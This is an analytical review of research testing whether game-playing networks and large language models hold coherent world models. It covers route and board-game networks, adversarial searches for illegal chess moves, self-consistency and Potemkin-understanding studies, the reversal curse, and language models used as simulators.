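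The internal results for the other two networks were much worse. By the same method, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13 per cent of intersections in the shortest-path network and 17 per cent in the noisy one. Probes correctly predicted where a turn would lead 24 and 12 per cent of the time, respectively. A trained probe could still identify the current intersection in the shortest-path network with 92 per cent accuracy, close to the original result, but editing the activations along the probe's directions produced the right turn only about a fifth of the time. These results are consistent with the two networks' poor scores. The networks may represent compass direction, since steering them towards a given bearing worked fairly well, but the evidence for a map is weak.

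### Random and expert games of Othello

Vafa and colleagues applied the same scores to the two versions of Othello-GPT, one trained on random legal games and the other on championship games. For compression, they looked for boards that at least two of a thousand random games had reached.

| | Random games | Championship games |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Distinction precision | 0.99 | 0.65 |
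| Distinction recall | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Valid games without detours | 100% | 100% |
| Valid games, 1% random detours | 99% | 66% |
| Valid games, 10% random detours | 97% | 5% |

The network trained on random games does nearly as well as a perfect model. It predicts almost the same continuations after different openings that lead to the same board, which supports the view that its internal board is coherent even though the network seems to compute it piecemeal. However, random games soon diverge, so most boards that two games share probably occur early. The score may therefore be weak evidence about later positions, where the board becomes harder to read from the activations.

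The championship network fails almost completely, and a few unexpected moves are enough to ruin its games. As in Manhattan, experts avoid moves that are legal but bad, which probably lowers the network's scores whatever it has learned about the board. Another, simpler explanation is that the championship network had less than a hundredth as many games to learn from. The contrast therefore doesn't show that random data are better than expert data in equal amounts.

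The Manhattan experiment is more informative on this point. The noisy-shortest-path and random-walk networks are the same size, but the first trained on its smaller set of routes five times, and the second trained on its set only once. Beckmann and colleagues count 8.4 billion training tokens, including turns, for the noisy-shortest-path network and 4.7 billion for the random-walk network. The random-walk network still scored much better on every measure, so the variety of routes seems to matter more than the amount of training.

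### Seating puzzles for language models

The third test gave large language models of the time, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, a puzzle in which a series of statements narrows down which of three seats each of three people is in. The state is the set of arrangements still possible. For example, "A is sitting in seat 2" and "B is two seats away from C" lead to the same state, because B and C can be two seats apart only if they sit at the ends. The same further statements are therefore consistent with either statement.

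The researchers first gave the models puzzles with enough statements to fix the whole arrangement. GPT-4 solved all of them, and Llama 3 with 70 billion weights solved 98 per cent. To test compression, they gave a model two sets of statements that allowed the same arrangements and asked about up to five further statements. The model failed if it allowed a statement after one set and ruled it out after the other. GPT-4 scored 0.21 and Llama 3 scored 0.25. Vafa and colleagues write that no model scored above 0.4, but their table lists 0.53 for a version of Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion weights. On distinction recall, the best models reached 0.57.

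These models are from 2024 and earlier, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The scores also don't show what kind of failure produced them. A model that judged each statement correctly 84 per cent of the time, with its errors scattered at random, would score about 0.21 on compression, the same as GPT-4. Showing that a model had separate, conflicting pictures of the seating would require evidence that its errors were systematic. Repeating the same questions would help, since a model whose answers to the same prompt vary is noisy, whereas a fragmented one should keep giving the same set of conflicting answers.

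The puzzles are the closest this method has come to ordinary language, and it can be applied to them only because three people in three seats allow just six arrangements. Vafa and colleagues name the restriction to finite automata as their main limitation. They expect the ideas of compression and distinction to carry over to richer domains, but nobody can list every sentence that could validly follow a children's story about Janet and Penny. Even a simple version of the test would need people to judge whether two beginnings of the story leave everything relevant the same.

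### Attempts to train networks that score better

Later researchers have used the Manhattan data to test new ways of training. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) note in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that a transformer, the type of network used in all these experiments, can look back at any earlier move, so it does not need to condense the history into a compact record of the state. Their method, NextLat, adds a second task, in which a small additional network must predict the main network's final activations after the next move, given that move and the final activations before it. If its predictions are always correct, and the activations also give correct next-move probabilities, then each set of activations must contain everything in the history that matters for the future.

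They trained four networks on the random walks, going through the data six times instead of once. One predicted only the next move. Two others also predicted several later moves, either separately or jointly, and the fourth used NextLat.

| Training task | Compression | Valid routes without detours | Valid routes, 75% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next move | 0.65 | 97.0% | 85% |
| Several moves, separately | 0.64 | 98.1% | 95% |
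| Several moves, jointly | 0.32 | 97.1% | 87% |
| NextLat | 0.71 | 98.7% | 95% |

NextLat was best or joint best on every measure. But the other results count against the idea that compression measures how well a network will cope with the unexpected. Vafa and colleagues had cited the match between their scores and the detour results as evidence that the scores work. Here, predicting several moves separately made the network much more robust to detours but did not improve compression. Predicting them jointly halved the compression score without reducing robustness. The earlier match may have come largely from comparing networks with very different training data.

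The exact values also depend on how researchers run the test. When Beckmann and colleagues tested the first and last of these networks with the original code, they obtained 0.52 and 0.56 instead of 0.65 and 0.71. They also found that a network scored 0.40 on compression after 200 training steps, when fewer than 2 per cent of its routes stayed on the map. The network produced the same wrong continuations after both histories, as the stateless system does in the town.

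It seems to be harder to improve a network trained on shortest paths. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, trained networks on the shortest-path routes to predict up to eight turns at once. They point out that this can encourage illegal shortcuts. For example, if the training routes are A to C to E and B to D to E, training a network to predict E two steps after A can strengthen a link from A to D, because D also leads to E, even though no route contains that link. This happened in a small linear model. To prevent it, they added a task much like NextLat's, which ties the network's predictions for later turns to its activations when it reaches those turns.

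Their best network had much more similar activations when two routes reached the same intersection with the same destination. The average similarity rose from 0.69 to 0.85, where 1 means identical. But compression rose only from 0.11 to 0.14, distinction precision fell from 0.36 to 0.29, and with 1 per cent random detours, the share of valid routes rose only from 69 to 73 per cent. Similar activations therefore don't guarantee similar outputs. The small differences that remain may determine which turns the network accepts, and making all activations more alike can also make different states harder to distinguish.

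Still, comparing activations could detect something that comparing outputs can't. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) applies compression and distinction to the neurons of a network that writes out intermediate steps. Compression is the number of neurons active after both of two histories that lead to the same state, divided by the number active after at least one of them. Distinction is 1 minus the same ratio for two histories that lead to different states. By these measures, the network did recover the automaton.

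By this measure, the stored list of routes would no longer pass, because two routes to D share no entries, whereas the correct map uses the same record of D for both. The patchwork would fail too, even at corners where its outputs happen to agree, because it has separate units for the two routes. But overlap may also be high just because the network is about to write the same next step in both cases and needs many of the same neurons to produce it. The measure is most useful where two states allow the same next moves and differ only later, as most boards do in the tall version of Connect Four.

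## Soundness and deliberately provoked errors

Random detours ruined many of the network's routes through Manhattan, but a deliberate search for the situations a network handles worst will usually find more errors. A single illegal move proves that the network doesn't follow the rules everywhere. Whether one such move, or a thousand found by search, shows that it has no world model is a separate question.

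### What soundness requires

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, call a network *sound* if, after every legal history s that can be continued, its move m(s) is in W(s), the set of legal moves after s. A network is *complete* if it can generate every legal sequence. Vafa and colleagues' definition of recovering a world requires both.

Balogh and Jelasity test only soundness because they consider soundness and completeness together unattainable. They cite E. Mark Gold's 1967 result that sample sequences alone aren't enough to learn a language exactly, even one that a finite automaton can describe, and a 2024 result by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan that sound generation is possible under reasonable assumptions. Roughly, a move that never occurs in the examples might be illegal or just rare, but a learner can remain sound by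 avoiding it. Testing soundness also requires no probability threshold, since only the network's chosen move counts.

A sound system needn't have a world model. Every street in the town with four corners runs both ways, so a traveller who starts by going east and then always reverses the last move never leaves the streets. This rule is sound, though it doesn't track which corner the traveller is on. It wouldn't work in chess, where the opponent can capture the piece before it moves back. An unsound system may still have a map that is good except for one wrong street.

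### Opponents that play for an illegal reply

Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 chess networks with 86 million weights each, using six sets of games and four training objectives. Three sets contained 500,000, 2 million and 10 million random legal games. The other three contained 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games played by the chess engine Stockfish against other engines, and 16 million human games from the website Lichess.

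The first objective was next-token prediction, with one token for a move's starting square and another for its destination. The second trained the network to spread its probability evenly over all legal squares, so that it would learn which moves are legal and not just which ones good players make. The other two objectives each added a linear probe to one of the first two and trained the network and probe together, to try to improve the network's representation of the board. On new games, the networks trained on the three largest sets made legal moves at least 99.75 per cent of the time.

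Each test started with the first ten moves of a training game, five by each side. An adversary then played White, making only legal moves, and the network played Black. The main attack looks one move ahead. For each legal White move, it finds the illegal reply that the network considers most probable, and it plays the move whose illegal reply has the highest probability. It succeeds if the network eventually makes an illegal move or wrongly declares the game over.

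This attack succeeded in 97 per cent of 1,000 tests against the next-token network trained on 10 million random games. White succeeded in 67 per cent when playing random legal moves, and in 17 per cent when playing the legal moves that the network ranked highest. A variant of the main attack adds up the probabilities of all illegal replies instead of using only the highest one. The table compares this variant with the other two ways of choosing White's moves, for next-token networks.

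| White's moves | 10 million random games | 8 million Stockfish games | 16 million Lichess games |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own preferred legal moves | 17% | 19% | 29% |
| Random legal moves | 67% | 15% | 11% |
| Search for illegal replies (variant) | 99% | 64% | 48% |

None of the 24 networks was sound, and neither were 24 others that used the LLaMA architecture. The main attack succeeded against the LLaMA networks in 98, 84 and 66 per cent of tests for the same three sets of games.

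### Rare errors and a determined search

Accuracy on new games measures average-case performance, while an attack looks for the worst case. The two can differ enormously without contradicting each other. In new random games, the network trained on 10 million random games makes an illegal move about 14 times in 10,000. Suppose these errors are scattered evenly over all positions, and White has about 30 legal moves to choose from. The adversary can then examine 30 positions per turn, and the chance that the network errs in at least one of them is

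1 − 0.9986³⁰ ≈ 0.04

At that rate, the first success would take about 24 turns on average, and the real attacks lasted about 26. The match is this close partly by luck, because the adversary's games aren't typical random games and about half its successes were false endings. Still, a network that is wrong only once in 700 moves could lose nearly every game to such an opponent, even if its errors had no pattern.

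The success rates also depend on how long the games last. Against random play, games with the Lichess next-token network lasted 50 moves on average after the opening, compared with 107 for the network trained on 10 million random games. The Lichess network has learned to play well, so it presumably often checkmates its opponent before making a mistake. This would help explain why it looks so robust in the table.

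The Lichess network trained to spread its probability over all legal moves shows the opposite pattern. On new games, 99.98 per cent of its moves were legal, the highest rate of the 24 networks, yet random play defeated it in 91 per cent of tests. It was not trained to prefer good moves, and its games lasted 132 moves on average. The training games had at most 150 moves, and many of the networks fail abruptly once a game passes that length.

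Balogh and Jelasity take these late failures as a sign that the networks don't use a representation of the board that is independent of the game's length. A less damaging explanation is that networks of the GPT-2 type learn a separate vector for each place in a sequence, and the vectors for places beyond the longest training game get no training. The LLaMA networks encode places differently, and some of them could still make legal moves past that limit. Balogh and Jelasity themselves suspect that the difference in encoding is the reason.

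Their breakdown of the attacks supports the same conclusion. Of the 91 percentage points for random play against this Lichess network, it attributes 15 to illegal moves and 2 to false endings, which leaves 74 unaccounted for. Such gaps are largest for the networks whose games run longest, so the remainder is probably mostly failures past the limit.

False endings can have different causes. When the Lichess next-token network was tested on its own preferred moves, false endings made up 21 of the 29 points. About 70 per cent of the Lichess games had ended early, usually because a player resigned, so a network that stops after a blunder may be imitating its training data correctly. But the random games contained no resignations, and the main attack there still produced false endings in 50 per cent of tests and illegal moves in 45 per cent.

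### Boards that have little effect on the moves

One adversary tested whether the board that a probe reads from these networks affects their moves. It chose the legal move that made the probe's reading least accurate. If the network relied on that reading, large errors in it should have led to many illegal moves. The attack did make the probes less accurate, but it succeeded in only 54 per cent of tests against the network trained on 10 million random games, less often than random play did.

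Balogh and Jelasity then checked whether each illegal move this attack produced would have been legal on the board the probe read. This was true of 14 per cent of the moves for the same network, and of 18 and 19 per cent for the Stockfish and Lichess next-token networks. Most of these networks' illegal moves were therefore illegal on both the real board and the probed one, so a mistaken board of the kind the probe reads can't explain them. In networks trained on the smaller sets, the share was as high as 58 per cent, so a wrong board may explain more of their errors.

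Training the probe together with the network didn't help either. After training on 10 million random games, the probe read essentially every square correctly on new games, but the main attack still succeeded in 98 per cent of tests, about as often as before.

The last piece of evidence concerns gradients, the directions in which a small change to the activations would most increase a given error. The gradients for the probe's error and the next-token error were almost at right angles in every network, which Balogh and Jelasity interpret as a sign that the two tasks use independent parts of the activations. This seems weaker than the other results. Two random directions in a space of 768 dimensions are nearly at right angles anyway. In random games, the next-token error also depends largely on which of many legal moves happened to come next, and knowing the board would not help predict that.

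Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the probed boards have no causal role in most of the models. Their evidence is good for the boards they probed, which came from the last layer. By then the network may already have used the board to choose a move, and what remains could be a copy it no longer uses. Researchers changed Othello-GPT's moves by editing its board over several layers, but the chess study didn't edit any activations. Its probes also labelled pieces as white or black, and linear probes with that labelling had missed the board in Othello-GPT. The chess probes were accurate, but the directions they found needn't be the ones the network uses. The middle layers could therefore still contain a board that the network uses to choose its moves.

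### Networks trained to output the whole position

*CHESS-WORLD-MODEL* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) makes the board the network's output, which removes the question of whether the network uses its board. The benchmark contains 10 million Lichess games for training and validation. After every move, the network must give 75 facts about the position: what is on each of the 64 squares, whose turn it is, which special moves are still available, and two move counters. A position counts as correct only if all 75 are right.

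They compared a transformer with three recurrent networks, which condense the game so far into a fixed-size record and update it after each move. The largest versions had between 35 and 43 million weights. All the models learned only from human games. The tests used new human games, random games cut to match their lengths, and random games played to the end.

| Network | Human games | Random games, human lengths | Random games, full length |
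|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 99.96% | 97.38% | 72.93% |
| SLiCE | 99.95% | 96.60% | 73.46% |
| Mamba-3 | 99.99% | 99.03% | 81.13% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 99.96% | 98.71% | 61.19% |

Memorised games don't explain the accuracy in the first column. About 17 per cent of the human test histories also occur in the training set, but accuracy on the others was at least 99.93 per cent. The second column is better evidence of general rules for updating a board, because players who move at random soon reach positions that people hardly ever reach. Those rules are imperfect, since the transformer got every position right in only 77 per cent of the shortened random games, compared with 99.6 per cent of the human games.

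The results in the third column look much worse, but they come from full random games, which last 328 moves on average, against 69 for the human games. Gated DeltaNet got 87 per cent of positions entirely right between moves 160 and 180 but only 13 per cent between moves 240 and 260, though it still got 98.6 per cent of the individual facts right in the later range. Many of the errors were in the move counters. Over all full-length random games, it had the whole board right in 87 per cent of positions but both counters right in only 66 per cent.

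So a network less than half the size of Balogh and Jelasity's can learn to track a chessboard in positions far from familiar ones, at least if its training rewards that directly. Size is therefore unlikely to be why their networks fail. The result doesn't establish that next-token training produces the same ability, and the jointly trained networks show that a network can track the board accurately and still make illegal moves.

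### A missing rule or the edge of a region

The provoked errors may show that the networks never learned a general rule. The rule for moving a bishop is the same in every position, whether or not a good player would reach it. To test the Lichess next-token network, Balogh and Jelasity replaced the ten opening moves from training games with random legal ones. The main attack had succeeded in just under 39 per cent of tests, but after 20, 40 and 60 random moves it succeeded in 67, 79 and 86 per cent. They conclude that the network hasn't captured the abstract rules of chess.

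But even the shortest random opening was twice as long as the original one, so the effect of unfamiliar positions can't be separated from the effect of later positions. Testing human openings of 20, 40 and 60 moves would separate the two. We would also expect this rise from a local world model, which is still a world model even though relying on it outside the positions it covers leads to errors.

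As with any local model, researchers must be able to describe the region's boundary without first looking at the errors. They could limit the region to games of up to 150 moves, or to positions that occur in human games if they can measure how typical a position is. An adversary that starts from ordinary openings and succeeds in 97 per cent of tests shows that the boundary is not far from those openings in at least one direction.

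As with Othello-GPT's rare mistakes, the pattern of errors should matter more than their number. Errors that cluster under a condition known in advance suggest a world model that works only within certain limits or has one wrong part. Scattered errors make it less likely that the network learned a general rule, unless its activations show that it represents the board correctly but uses that representation unreliably.

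The chess errors cluster to some extent. The most common ones always included attempts to move a piece that can't legally move, for example because it is blocked or the king is in check, and a mixed group that includes jumping over pieces and moving the king next to the other king. Networks trained on random games had the most trouble with kings, and those trained on large sets of good games with the next-token objective had the most trouble with pawns. A king's move depends on possible attacks from all over the board, so a network could represent every piece's position correctly and still get it wrong. Balogh and Jelasity found that the main attack kept working when the network chose at random among its four most probable tokens, and they infer that the attack finds whole regions of weakness. However, nearly every opponent, including the harmless ones, did better under those conditions.

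Clustering alone wouldn't show that a network has fragments, because a fragment also has to be coherent. Suppose a network outputs a move for a bishop that White captured earlier. If the network has a second, outdated board, its other moves should fit a position with the bishop still there, and it should repeat the error when the same position is reached through a different order of moves that includes the same capture.

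## Agreement between answers to different questions

A language model answers in words, so researchers can look for contradictions without listing every legal move. They ask about the same facts in several ways and check whether the answers could all be true at once. This works for a furnished room or a children's story as well as for a street map, as long as someone can tell which answers are compatible.

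### Four kinds of check

The table gives an example of each kind of check from the town with four corners, where A is north-west, B north-east, C south-west and D south-east.

| Check | First question | Second question | Conflicting answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Which corner is directly south of B? | Where does someone arrive who walks south from B? | D; C |
| Logical consequence | Is C south of A, and D east of C? | Is D south-east of A? | yes; no |
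| Reversed relation | Is B north of D? | Is D south of B? | yes; no |
| What-if | If the street between B and D closed, how would one get from B to D? | How many moves would that trip take? | west, south, east; one |

Comparing answers two at a time can miss a contradiction. Suppose a model says in three separate conversations that the library is north of the station, the station is north of the museum, and the museum is north of the library. Any two of these answers could be true of some town, but no town fits all three. The same is true of Lewis's example of the street and the railway.

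*Seeking in Space* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses linked questions about real rooms. A model moves through photographs of a room and then answers several questions at once. Some sets of questions ask for two distances and which is longer. Others ask where an object is for someone standing at the sofa and facing the lamp, and then for someone standing at the lamp and facing the sofa. These two viewpoints face each other, so an object on the left from one must be on the right from the other.

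### Turning disagreement into a score

The simplest score is the share of question pairs with conflicting answers. But when two yes-or-no answers ought to match, random answers match half the time. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, therefore correct for chance:

adjusted agreement = (C − p) / (1 − p)

C is the share of pairs that agree, and p is the share expected from guessing. If C is 0.89 and p is 0.5, the adjusted agreement is 0.78.

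Even a corrected score can mislead, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. A model that answers "yes" with a probability of 0.9 will give different answers to the same question asked twice 18 per cent of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Disagreement between two wordings means little unless it exceeds this baseline, which can be measured by repeating the same question. Mancoridis and Hitzig reran 200 of their tests five times each, and on average 92 per cent of a test's runs gave its most common result.

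Ambiguous wording also causes false contradictions. "Left of the chair" can mean the viewer's left or the chair's own. *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models* (2026) pairs relations such as "north", "close" and "far" with their negations, and a place can be neither clearly close nor clearly far. Liu and colleagues ask only about objects with no others of their kind in the room, and they leave out objects within 20 degrees of the boundary between two directions. They also dropped phrases such as "the larger table" because their human checkers couldn't reliably tell which table was meant.

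A question can also leave facts unstated, and a model may fill them in differently each time. One control is to state every relevant fact. Another is to measure how much irrelevant context changes the answers. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) uses the second method. For example, before asking which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, it adds that an artist might release an EP in any year of their career. It collects 30 answers with such additions and 30 without, and compares the two distributions. By this measure, a model that says "yes" 60 per cent of the time both with and without the additions is perfectly consistent, although its individual answers often contradict each other.

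Wu and colleagues found that answers were more likely to be right when added context changed them less. On arithmetic problems, a right answer scored higher than a wrong one on this measure of consistency about 92 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent when consistency was measured by repeated sampling and 84 per cent when it was measured by paraphrase. On a set of statistics questions, the right answer scored higher only 60 per cent of the time, where chance would be 50 per cent.

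Some models contradict themselves because they tend to agree with whatever statement they are given. *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that models that generate text about images rarely changed their verdict on a statement when "left" was replaced with "right". A system that answers "yes" to everything is consistent under paraphrase but contradicts itself on every such swap. Like those of the stateless system in the town, its contradictions aren't evidence of two conflicting maps. Researchers can detect this tendency by including pairs of questions whose correct answers differ.

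### Potemkin understanding

The best-known study of this kind is *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025). The title refers to Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't fit it, and then said they didn't rhyme.

Exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few, predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions can expose the mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a set of questions a *keystone*. If models can misunderstand a concept in ways that people don't, they may answer the keystone questions correctly and still lack the concept.

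Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2 per cent of the definitions were correct. For the concepts a model had defined correctly, the error score for applying them was 0.55 when classifying examples and 0.40 for both generating and editing them. The classification score is doubled so that guessing gives 1, which means the models misclassified about 28 per cent of examples.

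These failures alone could come from an understanding that is slightly wrong but self-consistent, which would be a false world model rather than a fragmented one. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues had each model produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether the result was an example. Their score, which is twice the rate of disagreement, averaged 0.22, so the models contradicted themselves about 11 per cent of the time. GPT-4o scored 0.64, while o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which were trained to reason at length before answering, scored 0.03 and 0.04.

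A third procedure had models write new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answer them, and grade the answers. The doubled disagreement averaged 0.62. In the study, this is a lower bound on misunderstanding. The models ranked very differently than in the earlier test of agreement with their own examples, so the two procedures can't both be measuring a single quality of coherence. Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o, the worst in the earlier test, were among the three best in this one, and Gemini 2.0 went from third best to worst.

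The claim that no human would fail in these ways is the weakest part of the study. It rests on selected examples, with no comparison group of people doing the same tasks. Plenty of people can define a Shakespearean sonnet but can't write one, because writing one also takes skill with metre and rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues did check whether giving a definition is too easy a test of understanding, by also requiring correct classifications. Models that passed this longer test did only modestly better on further questions. That is a good reply to the worry about definitions, but it doesn't establish how people would do.

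The evidence for conflicting concepts is also less direct than it looks, because a single, somewhat unreliable understanding could produce the average result. If a model errs 6 per cent of the time when producing an example and 6 per cent of the time when judging it, and the errors are independent, the two answers will disagree about 11 per cent of the time. GPT-4o's much higher rate of disagreement is harder to explain this way, but it would be evidence of fragments only if the errors followed a stable cue and were consistent with one another.

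Mancoridis and Hitzig's 2026 study extends the method to ten models and 491 concepts. Adjusted agreement was 0.89 when models judged their own valid examples, but 0.60 when they judged lists of examples. In one failure, Gemini 2.5 Pro listed attributes of the six-yard line on a football pitch and then denied that the line had all of them. The more consistent models also reproduced more medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed, although within a single model, consistency on a concept didn't predict mistakes about it. This pattern fits the possibility that some models are consistently wrong, but with ten models it is only suggestive, and Mancoridis and Hitzig say that their tests don't fully separate consistency from a tendency to say yes.

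### The reversal curse

In 2023, Berglund, Tong and colleagues used the term "reversal curse" for a model's failure to use a fact in the opposite direction from the one it learned. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), their training data paired invented names with invented descriptions, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". A model that learned only sentences in this order generally could not name the film's director.

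Next-word training could explain this. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that the sentence trains the model to predict the description from the name, but not the reverse. The model's failure is closer to Jack's trouble with apartment 23-H than to Lewis's conflicting beliefs. The model can use the information to answer only one of the questions, but it needn't believe that somebody else directed the film.

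Later models still have a milder form of the problem. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with eight answers to each question. They first checked whether a model could complete each fact in its original passage. For the facts it could complete, GPT-5 without extended reasoning answered 82.9 per cent of direct questions and 74 per cent of reversed ones correctly. With extended reasoning, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2.

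In multiple-choice tests, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the models they were easier. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the two-way association but can't always recall it. This may credit the models with too much. If a question asks which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club and lists Oasis as an option, a model could in principle answer without a link from the club to the band, by going through the options and recalling where each band first played.

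Training can remove the gap in behaviour between forward and reversed questions without clearly joining the two directions. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained small models to fill in hidden words on either side of a sentence. On facts about fictional celebrities, one model answered 86 per cent of reversed questions correctly and another 45 per cent. Both scores fell to zero when the name that the reversed question asks for was never hidden in training.

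They then compared activations just before each answer. A fact and its reverse were no closer together than largely unrelated facts, and a linear probe found no distinctive step from one to the other. Coda-Forno and colleagues infer that the model stores the two as separate entries. The stored list of routes is similar, since it gives consistent answers at corner D without any shared record of D. A shared record might still exist in another part of the network, or it might connect the two directions in a nonlinear way, and the researchers acknowledge the second possibility. But their result is a good reason not to infer from two matching answers that the model stores a single fact.

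### Paraphrases and logical rewrites in newer models

In 2021, Elazar and colleagues tested whether language models gave the same facts under different phrasings. Calderon and colleagues compared questions close to the source's wording with more natural versions and found no significant effect of phrasing in 104 comparisons. But they compared overall performance, and a model can do equally well under two phrasings while getting different facts wrong.

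For *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 question families, each with a base question and four rewrites, and tested models on them in April 2026. In one family, the base question is whether cats are mammals, and a rewrite is whether it is *not* the case that it is *not* true that cats are mammals. A family counts as consistent only if all five answers are correct.

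| Model | Correct on base question | Consistent families |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, extended reasoning | 96.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4, extended reasoning | 92.9% | 86.6% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% |

Changing a sentence to the passive voice caused few errors. For GPT-5.4-mini without extended reasoning, the hardest rewrite was the contrapositive, which turns "if it rains, the ground is wet" into "if the ground isn't wet, it isn't raining". The model got both the base question and this rewrite right in 72.4 per cent of cases.

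The family score combines inconsistency with ordinary error. A model that gave the same wrong answer five times would be consistent but fail. The score also falls quickly when there are five chances to make a mistake. If GPT-5.4-mini's failures on the different rewrites were independent, it would get about 59 per cent of typical families entirely right, very close to the measured figure. Its errors do depend on an identifiable cue, the form of the question, but a model that loses track of two negations probably doesn't have a second world model in which cats aren't mammals.

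Extended reasoning raised GPT-5.4's consistency on nested negation from 50 to 94 per cent but lowered it from 92 to 20 per cent on questions with words like "all" and "some". The model began answering "cannot be determined" to many of these 250 questions, and all 119 such answers were wrong according to the answer key. Unstated assumptions might explain some of them. "All the shops in the square are bakeries" implies that some are bakeries only if the square has any shops, and a more careful reader may not assume that it does. Across the other categories combined, extended reasoning raised GPT-5.4's consistency from 85.7 to 97.7 per cent.

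Results for the newest models are harder to interpret because vision and memory also affect them. In the photographed rooms, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 87.5 per cent on comparing distances but 54 on estimating them, where answers could earn partial credit. People who saw the most useful views scored 98.1 and 65. A model with one blurred map could estimate distances of 2 and 3 metres as 2.5 and 3.6 metres and still say correctly that the second is longer, because comparing takes less precision than estimating. The models also kept only their starting image and the eight most recent ones, so two answers might conflict because the model had lost a view.

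### Language models as simulators

A language model that simulates an environment answers a what-if question at every step. The Decoder's *LLMs could serve as world models for training AI agents, study finds* reports on a test with five text environments. The model had to predict the next situation from the current one and an action, such as putting a cup in a coffee machine.

Given three examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 77 per cent of the time in a simulated household. Two much smaller models, further trained on records of actions and their results, were right more than 99 per cent of the time there. They reached about 98.6 per cent in a science laboratory, but only about 70 per cent in a set of narrative puzzles.

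The researchers also had software agents plan inside the simulation and then carry out the plans in the real environment. In the more structured environments, these plans succeeded more than 90 per cent as often as plans made by acting in the real environment. In an online shop the figure was around 70 per cent, but it rose to nearly 100 when the simulation began with real observations of the shop. The model apparently captured how shopping works but was missing information about the current state, in this case what the shop sold. Such a gap needn't involve any contradiction. These measures also compare the simulation with the environment, so they don't directly test whether the model's predictions agree with one another.

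Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, had five language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, write down their simulators of nine simple games. Each language model read a description of each game and produced a formal model listing the players, states, possible actions, probabilities of each result, and what each player can observe. Each did this three times per game, which gave 135 game models.

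A mechanical audit checked that each of the 135 game models ran and that, for example, its probabilities added up to one. All but one passed. The researchers then compared the models with reference versions they had written themselves, ignoring differences in names and following each game for up to three moves. Only 28 matched exactly, and the average score was 0.37 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

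Most often, the language models added structure that wasn't in the description. One game had two possible bids, and its description ruled out invented amounts. Claude Opus 5 allowed four bids and produced a model with 101 states. This world model is false by the standards of the original description, but the audit couldn't detect the error because a game with four bids is as coherent as one with two.

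A mismatch isn't always an error, because the comparison also penalises a model that splits one state into two without changing the game, and some descriptions allow more than one reasonable formalisation. Agreement varied more between games than between language models, which suggests that some games were harder to define precisely.

The repeated runs help separate stable choices from noise. The researchers used identical prompts and set the randomness to zero, though the output of hosted models can still vary at that setting. All three versions were equivalent to one another in 15 of the 45 combinations of language model and game, but all three matched the reference in only four. In the other 11, the language model produced the same game three times, but not the one the researchers intended.

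### Showing a model its own contradictions

When a model contradicts itself, the most informative follow-up is to show it both answers and see what it revises. Most of the evidence on this is indirect, and Mancoridis and Hitzig describe findings on self-correction in general as mixed. GPT-4o's rejection of its own rhymes shows that a model can sometimes detect a fault, which is only the first step in correcting it.

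Djaffal and colleagues gave models further attempts when a game model failed an initial check. At first 124 of the 135 game models passed, and after 30 more calls all of them did. The repairs succeeded, but an outside program had found the faults, and a game could pass without matching its description. Extended reasoning, by contrast, led GPT-5.4 to abandon correct answers, including those to 24 of the 50 base questions about "all" and "some".

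Coda-Forno and colleagues' experiments include a stricter test of whether a correction carries over. In this test, a small network learned 39,800 statements about invented entities. Nearly all the facts appeared in both directions, but 200 appeared only in the forward direction. With ordinary next-word training, the network answered almost none of the 200 reversed questions, even though it had seen thousands of other facts stated both ways.

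Changing activations directly seems to generalise better, at least for positions in images. In *Who Is Left of Whom?*, Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026) used artificial scenes to find directions in the activations of three models that affected their answers about which object was to the left of another. They then used these directions to change the models' activations on ordinary photographs. In most settings, the models became more accurate, and their answers became more consistent when two objects swapped places or the question swapped their roles. The researchers had to apply the correction during each run, and it improved how the models processed positions without changing any stored belief.

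To test repair directly, a researcher could show the model its three conflicting answers about the library, the station and the museum, ask it to resolve the conflict, and then ask new questions, such as which of the three places is farthest south. The researcher should also show it sets of answers that don't conflict, because a model that changes its answers whenever it is challenged would otherwise seem good at repair. Changing the order of the answers would show whether the model just keeps the last one. If its replies to the new questions all fit the revised layout, the model has combined its answers into one consistent layout, at least for that conversation. If it changes the disputed answer but still gives directions that fit the old one, it has corrected that answer without resolving the conflict.

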